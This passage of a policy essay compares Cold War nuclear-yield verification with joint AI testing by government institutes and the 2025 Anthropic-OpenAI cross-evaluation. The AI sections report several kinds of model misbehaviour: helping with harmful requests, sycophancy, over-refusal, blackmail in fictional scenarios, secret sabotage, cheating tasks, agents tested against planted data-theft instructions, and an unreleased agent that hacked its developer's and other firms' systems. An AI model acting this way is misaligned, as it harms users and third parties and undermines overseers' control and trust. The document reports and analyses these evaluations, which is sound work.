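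The formulas differ because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much more of the seismic wave than the cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would give a yield of 467 kilotons for that magnitude.

American analysts allowed for this by subtracting a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes. The Office of Technology Assessment discusses a value of 0.35. If b is 0.75 at both sites, leaving out this correction multiplies the estimated yield by

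10^(0.35/0.75) = 10^0.467 ≈ 2.9.

A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like a test of about 440 kilotons. An analyst who made a small error in the correction, subtracting 0.25 instead of 0.35, would estimate the same test at 204 kilotons and might report a violation.

American panels of seismologists had good indirect evidence for a larger correction. They repeatedly advised increasing it, and the government did so several times. Some seismic waves travel along the surface and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. When scientists compared American and Soviet explosions with equally strong surface waves, the waves that had passed through the deep rock were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker for the American explosions.

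The remaining error was random. The State Department estimated the uncertainty as a factor of two, so that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that combining several kinds of seismic wave could reduce this to a factor of about 1.5. If three independent methods are each uncertain by a factor of two, their average is uncertain by a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

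A country that tests right at the 150-kiloton limit should expect about half its tests to measure slightly above it. With a bias correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, as did roughly the same number of American tests under the same method. With a correction of 0.35, the six largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons from the deep waves alone, and 150 when analysts included surface waves where they had them. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit.

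The administration also pointed out that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the treaty was signed. This was weaker evidence, since the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from their Arctic site.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists got instruments near the Soviet test site before the US government did. The Soviet Union had unilaterally stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. American and Soviet scientists would run them together and make the data public.

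The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size for the stations to record. One used only ten tons of explosive, and a station 255 kilometres away picked it up clearly even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

The stations could not settle the yield dispute, because data from a ten-ton explosion reveal little about one 15,000 times larger. Seismologists also disagreed about how far results from one region would apply to the rest of the Soviet Union. But the project provided open data from a place that the US government had studied only from a distance, and showed that the Soviet government would let foreign scientists work near its test site.

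In July 1987 the Soviet government officially invited American scientists to measure an explosion at the Soviet test site, both seismically and with the method Washington preferred, in return for the same access in Nevada. This offer was risky for a government that had cheated, because a better calibration would also correct the estimates for every earlier Soviet test and so could have exposed past violations.

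### Two explosions, two teams

The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX. Lamb (1988) explains the physics behind it in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. For the first few thousandths of a second, the shock wave from a nuclear explosion is so strong that the surrounding rock behaves like a fluid. Close to the bomb, the speed of the shock at a given distance rises roughly with the square root of the yield, so doubling the yield makes the shock about 40 percent faster.

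Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave moves outward, it crushes and short-circuits the cable. Instruments on the surface continuously measure how much cable is left, which shows how far the shock wave has travelled. The engineers then compare the shock wave's progress with a model of the rock to estimate the yield.

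The method works best for large explosions. According to Lamb's figures, the shock from a 150-kiloton bomb in granite becomes much less sensitive to yield about 20 metres from the explosion. For a one-kiloton bomb, this happens within four metres, so a small error in the position of the cable would spoil the estimate.

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try the method in each country, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each explosion had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, and both sides would measure it with cables and seismometers. Each side also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests. In his statement on the first explosion, President Reagan said he hoped it would give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

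The Department of Energy's *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, a list of files from the experiment, gives a sense of the work involved. In Nevada, Soviet scientists watched the Americans weigh the equipment that would go down the hole with the bomb. The two sides spent weeks on "anti-intrusiveness" devices, meant to stop the measuring equipment from collecting information about the weapon. The list also includes files on the test site's cafeteria hours and security briefings.

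The Americans fired the Nevada explosion, named Kearsarge, on 17 August 1988. Two days later the Soviet team asked for an exact reference for the moment of the explosion. On 25 August the two sides exchanged their measurements of the shock wave's progress.

Timing caused more trouble at Semipalatinsk. From late August until the day before the explosion on 14 September, the teams exchanged papers about the signal that would start the American recorders. A file dated six days after the explosion is titled "Denial of Verifiable Timing". When the useful part of a measurement lasts about a hundredth of a second, a party that controls the starting signal has some control over the result.

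The governments classified the official results. In October 1988 the New York Times reported that the American team's cable measurements at Semipalatinsk had given 115 kilotons and the Soviet team's 122. In 1989 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström estimated 113 kilotons from seismic waves. The highest figure is only 8 percent above the lowest.

This agreement was closer than the methods' stated accuracy would suggest. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 115 kilotons could mean a yield anywhere from 88 to 150. One explosion could not show which method was better, but it did show that seismologists using a suitable bias correction could match the result of a team measuring at the test site.

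Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, later recalculated the yields of Soviet tests at the site. Five tests between 1976 and 1988 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, the highest at 170, but all were close enough to it to be consistent with compliance. Sykes could not rule out violations of 10 percent or less.

In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. Each side could use cables at the other's tests if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and could also record them at seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it came into force on 11 December.

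### Why 1988 succeeded

In 1958, the Geneva experts had to predict how a network that did not yet exist would perform against explosions of any size, anywhere in the world, set off by a government trying to hide them. New evidence could reopen their conclusions. The scientists in 1988 had to estimate the size of one explosion at a known place and time, with the host's help, and the two sides could compare results within days.

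Control of the data had changed too. In 1958 nearly all the evidence about underground nuclear explosions was American, so the Soviets could suspect that a discouraging revision was a bargaining move. The Americans were just as suspicious of Soviet data. In March 1960 the Soviets exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Because the report lacked supporting details, Latter replied, "I personally do not accept the Russian statement."

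Richards and Zavales think the Soviet report was about right. If the Americans had followed it up, they might have discovered the difference between the test sites decades earlier. They would also have seen that the proposed magnitude limit of 4.75 allowed about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, so Moscow had been willing to accept a much stricter limit than either side realised. In 1988 each side had its own instruments at both explosions, and independent seismologists around the world could record the explosions too.

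Politics also favoured the later experiment. In 1961 the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin and both had weapons they wanted to test. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the joint experiment at the same summit where they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They were also asking less of their militaries, because both countries had already said they were keeping to the 150-kiloton limit. The ratified treaty was shallow by the definition of depth used earlier, since its main new requirement was that each side let the other observe its tests.

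### Did the cable method delay a full ban?

Some supporters of a complete ban on testing suspected that the Reagan administration was promoting CORRTEX to avoid one. The technical part of their case is strong. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside a bomb whose location the host has disclosed, so it cannot find a secret explosion, and Lamb calls it "not relevant to a comprehensive test ban". The Office of Technology Assessment judged it of little use even for a treaty with a low limit. Seismic stations can detect secret explosions and monitor a low limit, and the office estimated that once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site, seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

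The Reagan administration described a full test ban as a long-term objective but opposed one for the foreseeable future. On the day of the Nevada explosion, Reagan said that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. In August 1986 the House of Representatives had voted to cut off money for tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit and American monitoring. The House dropped the measure before that autumn's Reykjavik summit, after the administration agreed to submit the 1974 treaty, which set a much higher limit, to the Senate.

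None of this proves that officials chose CORRTEX to cause delay. They had a real reason to want it, since they distrusted remote seismic estimates and CORRTEX did not depend on the disputed bias correction. The experiment also helped the other side of the argument by giving seismologists an independent measurement for calibrating the Soviet site. The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested using CORRTEX for a few such calibration explosions as a step towards lower limits.

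The routine inspections Washington had fought for were of little use to it, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force. American teams therefore never measured a Soviet weapons test under it. When states agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996, they based its underground monitoring on a worldwide network of seismic stations.

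## Running a joint test: governments and AI models

The nearest AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment is a set of three tests that government institutes ran together between November 2024 and July 2025. Their governments were on friendly terms and had no treaty to verify. The institutes wanted to know whether testers in different countries would get the same result from the same AI model.

They belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The American institute was the first chair. NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, listed four priorities for the network: safety research, good testing practice, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting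 test results, and wider information sharing.

### One model, three scores

In the weeks before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) and two software platforms, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Their results appear in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

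The first benchmark consisted of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans scored it at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporeans at 89.9, so the model seemed to make nearly three times as many mistakes in the Singaporean test as in the American one. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

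The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The British scored it at 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the Americans at 82.7. This time the gap came from the prompts, not a bug. The American team had spent longer on its prompt, which gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two had used basic instructions. The American score was closer to the model's best performance, and the British score was closer to its performance with a basic prompt.

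In 1988 each bomb had a single yield for both sides to estimate, whereas a model's score can vary among reasonable ways of asking the questions. If an agreement had set a pass mark of 80 on this benchmark, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore without anyone cheating.

Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make the comparison fairer.

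### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. Members translated or checked questions in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, producing 6,000 new prompts. They tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with these prompts to see whether the safeguards on privacy, crime and intellectual property held up outside English.

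Another AI model graded the responses, and then people from the member institutes reviewed them in their own languages. The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages. But according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the human reviewers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An automated judge may therefore be least reliable in the languages where safeguards most need checking. The human reviewers also disagreed over how to grade responses, even within one language and with detailed guides.

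The British team also tested Mistral Large's hacking skills, using a public benchmark and one that France had developed internally, with 13,000 prompts. Members agreed on the settings in advance and analysed the results with the same software, so they avoided the debugging they had needed the previous November. France gave up a little secrecy by letting another government run its test.

The network warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a system was unsafe or fit for release. The exercises were meant to improve methods, and no member had promised to act on a score.

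### Testing agents

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes this exercise as the network's largest test to date.

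In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the fraud and leak tests in detail. The teams wrote simulated tools so that an agent could appear to send money or email without doing so. Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to open a file containing a planted instruction to steal data. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

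Human reviewers marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. One model passed about 57 percent of tasks in its best language, and the other passed about 35 percent in its best. In the earlier conversational tests, the highest pass rates were about 99 percent. UK AISI cautions that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, but treats the gap as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

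The scoring rules are another reason for caution. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and in the third group it also failed if it could not work the tools, so some failures came from agents that were clumsy or overcautious rather than dangerous. The samples were also small. The datasets Seah and colleagues list total 158 tasks per language, so a score of 57 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. That is precise enough to separate the two models, but not to rank languages a few points apart.

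Two other AI models judged the same attempts. One disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient. If all its disagreements had been lenient ones, the judge with the lower rate could have reported 80 percent for a model that people scored at 57 percent. The true disagreement may have been larger, because the reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts while making their own.

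Translation was harder than it had been for chatbots because an agent's tools are pieces of code. The teams had to decide whether to translate a tool's name as well as the text it returned. They followed the usual coding practice in each language so that the tests would resemble what users of that language would encounter.

For the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models with the same settings and then varied them. One model became less accurate as they raised the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, while the other hardly changed. Using one temperature for every model could therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. Doubling the text an agent could produce on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent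 of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they could do.

### Writing down the method

The network does not appear to have published a joint test since then. Its members have instead worked on written guidance. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published the points they agreed on in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out these points.

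Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and choose settings that suit that purpose, whether it is to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and publish enough for others to repeat the test. They should report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and make headline findings understandable to non-specialists. Tests should also take account of different languages and cultures.

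The members left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm;
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short;
- how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

The members discussed how to test but not, at least in public, which result would be bad enough to stop a release.

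In July 2026 the network, by then renamed NAAIMES, met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It sensibly resolves the November 2024 disagreement. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may write different prompts for different models if they want to find the most each can do. They should also check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

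The guidance applies only to automated tests that already exist, and mostly to tests of ability. It doesn't cover agents, red-teaming or the interpretation of results, although the network made common approaches to interpretation one of its founding priorities. Individual institutes have tried to fill some gaps. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding material such as weapons-related questions and ways to bypass safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators to first ask which decision a test will inform, whereas the joint exercises were designed not to inform any.

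### Friends with different aims

Two of the founding institutes changed direction while the exercises were under way. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias and free speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to improve the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.

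The American part in the joint tests shrank over the same months.

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | ran tests |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | input and analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | unnamed | none |

The members gave no public reason for the American absence in July, a month after Lutnick's changes. The United States was back by December, when CAISI hosted the group's meeting in San Diego. The UK government then announced that the group, with Britain as coordinator, had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

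The UK and US governments described the February 2026 statement differently. UK AISI presented shared methods as a way to build trust in AI and help people adopt it. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests. NIST also points out that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work. The network's guidance document builds on a NIST draft, so the United States is shaping the common method although it did not join the most recent joint test.

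The centre continues to develop tests at home. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its work with Scale AI on 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. A Scale executive stressed that models must not see such questions in advance, which is a good reason for a government not to share them with other governments, even friendly ones.

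The European Union's position is different because its AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine developers that break the rules. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the July 2025 cybersecurity tests. The network's guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If European officials used the guidance to decide what counts as a valid test, a method based on an American draft for voluntary use could help determine whether an American company had broken European law. This has not happened, but the possibility gives Washington a reason to care about the guidance's wording.

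Allied testers also depend on the US government for access to the strongest American models. In June 2026 Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. The G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The network never had this problem in its exercises, because most of the models it tested were open for anyone to download.

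### The Paris call

By September 2026 some members wanted to go beyond shared methods. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission were among 22 who called for mandatory testing before release and asked the UN to explore a new institution that could verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

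France then made its own attempt on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and company executives, mostly by video, and published the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models that draws on the network's work and pays particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. They also promised to put non-sensitive test results in a standard format into a public repository and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

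Six states signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society organisations. Canada and France were the only members of the testing network to sign. Britain and Japan attended. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as a supporter, but the official list does not include it. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, mentions no EU representatives among the participants, although the EU makes many of the rules for its members.

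BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Scott Bessent attended the meeting for the United States and spoke the next day about exchanging testing methods with China. The American government may prefer arrangements that it negotiates directly and can leave easily.

The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Voluntary promises sometimes change what companies do, but these are so loosely worded that an outsider would struggle to show that anyone had broken them.

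### What members have given up

The network's members have made small sacrifices to cooperate. They translated thousands of prompts and opened their code to each other, and France shared an internal test. Singapore might not have found its scoring error alone. Nine members also ran the agent tests without the United States, which showed that the work did not depend on its largest participant.

But none of the exercises put anything important at risk. The first two used downloadable models, and the third withheld the models' names, so no government had to publish a damaging result about a company it wanted to protect. When the members turned from running tests to writing guidance, they had even less at stake. The network is therefore a shallow arrangement. It offers members hardly any cover for cheating, because it has no prohibitions they could secretly break.

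The Paris call could demand more of its signatories, because a public repository of results would eventually include bad ones. Canada would be an early case to watch, because its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before signing. Cohere, an AI developer, signed the same text, and its test results would belong in the repository.

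## Rival companies that test each other

The governments in the testing network mostly examined models that anyone could download. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's commercial models while competing for the same customers.

### The 2025 exercise

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its "reasoning" models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and published its account (OpenAI, 2025) on the same day, 27 August.

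Each company tested the other's models through the API that business customers use, without the extra instructions and filters built into products such as ChatGPT. Each also relaxed some of its other safety filters for its rival, because they would have blocked the test prompts. The companies ran their own in-house tests with few changes and exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings.

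Anthropic did most of its testing with an AI "auditor", a version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The auditor simulated users and made up situations, starting from 250 written instructions. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them. Bowman and colleagues based their misuse scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

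They found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". In these tests, o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it, including requests for bomb recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks. A simple direct request was usually enough to get this help. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. Some at first questioned a user's apparent delusions but encouraged them after a few turns.

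o3 was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4 percent of the auditor's extreme scenarios, against less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, o3 did it in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the others.

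A second Anthropic auditing tool, which used no prepared scenarios, investigated each model 50 times. This time o3 was no better than the Claude models. Anthropic's two tools had therefore given conflicting results for the same rival product, much as the American, British and Singaporean institutes had disagreed about Llama.

OpenAI ran different tests. In one, the testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. In another, they asked 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models and were most vulnerable to harmful questions put in the past tense, as though they were about history.

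OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding cover for discriminating against tenants. Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful criteria and a reminder of fair-housing rules, and the grader marked this as a failure.

The models differed most clearly on factual questions they had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models refused as many as 70 percent of them. OpenAI's models answered far more, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. The choice between a model that refuses more questions and one that gives more wrong answers is partly a product decision that a test can't settle.

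OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to cheat or lie, such as a programming job that was impossible to finish. It ran each task 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

### Two biases

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and their reports contain evidence of two biases that pull in opposite directions.

A lab's testing software suits its own models better than a rival's. Anthropic's auditor gave models their tools through plain text, in a format Anthropic had tuned for Claude, instead of through OpenAI's usual mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of all transcripts, often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic's software also could not carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which probably handicapped o3 and o4-mini. In a test of whether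 a model could secretly sabotage a task, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the testing software. They left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with their software.

A tester's questions are hardest for its own models. OpenAI's red-teamers wrote one set of prompts by attacking particular models until an attack succeeded, then replayed them to Claude. The Claude models beat o3 on this set, as OpenAI expected. OpenAI had also built the cheating tasks around its own smaller reasoning models, just as Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

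A rival's model may pass a cross-test only because nobody looked for its particular weaknesses. A failure is stronger evidence once somebody has read the transcript and ruled out the grader and the software as causes. Cross-tests are therefore better for finding faults than for certifying that a product is safe.

The companies drew modest conclusions. OpenAI said the exercise had confirmed its research priorities, and Anthropic said it had improved its tools. Bowman and colleagues expected coordinated testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because it takes so much organising, and thought that publicly released test materials would spread more easily. Because the models were already on sale, neither company had to decide whether to hold one back. All six models have since been superseded, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out.

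### Access that a rival can withdraw

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude between the testing and the publication, Wired reported on 1 August 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

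The companies had already finished the safety exercise when the dispute arose, and they still published it. Anthropic also said that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. But that promise is hard to apply, because an engineer trying to beat a rival's product and a researcher checking whether it is dangerous may send it much the same questions. The company that owns the model decides which purpose a user has.

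OpenAI later made a similar decision about another competitor, announcing in August 2026 that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought. Business Standard's *OpenAI to end deal with SpaceX-owned Cursor, deepening Musk-Altman clash* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reason, that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Cursor was a customer rather than a safety tester, but it had depended on the same kind of access.

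### The contract of 2026

A binding contract would make access harder to withdraw. OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers worked on one in early 2026, according to The Information's report of 21 September, which SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* summarises in Korean. The terms described earlier (API access, with neither company keeping the other's data) did not cover unreleased models, as 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* states.

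There is no public evidence that the companies ever signed the deal. SBS cites a person familiar with the talks who said it was unclear whether they had concluded it before a serious OpenAI security incident in July. Ehsan repeats a second-hand statement that they abandoned it "for unknown reasons". *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the same talks as ongoing. Both companies declined to comment. The later accounts interpret The Information's original report but add no new reporting.

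People became interested in such a contract after an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days in July hacking into OpenAI's own systems and those of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Even a signed contract would not have given Anthropic the right to test that agent. At a conference on 15 September, Musk made a more demanding proposal, that competing laboratories review each other's models before release.

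The promise not to keep data addresses the fear of distillation, but if "data" includes the model's responses, the tester must delete the evidence for its own findings. In 2025 OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes only because its staff could go back and read Claude's responses. To preserve the evidence, the companies could let the model's owner keep the transcripts and show them to an agreed referee when the companies disagree.

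### A standards body of their own

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have a more ambitious plan for a permanent organisation. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

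Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

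SAFA does not seem to have launched. Claims that it already exists come from weak sources, and the more reliable reports from late September describe a group that was still listing possible leaders and had not yet approached some of them.

The companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes largely from the government. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its rules. SAFA would begin with none of this. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

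The companies had wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first.

Other developers have reason to worry about what the three agree on. 李 reports that SAFA is not expected to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) in its first round. But SAFA would set the threshold for which models need evaluation, so these developers could later come under standards they had not helped to write. Some people in the industry fear this would become a barrier to entry, especially for open models.

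Their concern is reasonable, because a neutral-sounding rule can favour one business model. If SAFA required every developer to be able to switch off a model after an incident, a company that sells access through an API could comply within minutes, but one that had published its weights could not comply at all. The rule might still be good for safety, but outsiders could not tell whether the leaders had adopted it for safety or for profit. Giving open-model developers votes would help, as would a government body with the power to reject rules.

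### When cooperation breaks competition law

American antitrust law is harshest on competitors who agree to restrict what they produce. Courts usually treat shared safety research and technical standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Agreeing with rivals to delay models is therefore legally riskier than testing a rival's model.

The companies have recently come close to the second. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's remark that coordinating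 on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The suit challenges the slowdown but not the testing. A cross-test that let one company block another's release would combine testing with a slowdown, and SAFA's standards could do the same if members agreed that none would release a model until all members had met the standards.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies needed no waiver to work together on safety, and compared their work to cooperation among airlines. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff evidently thought some legal protection would help, and proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the measure had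 gone into the annual defence bill, but that any AI proposal had slim odds of passing by the end of the year. As described, the exemption covers sharing information, so it would be less useful to companies that wanted to agree on a delay.

### Reactors, chemicals and cars

Other industries have tried to police themselves, with very different results.

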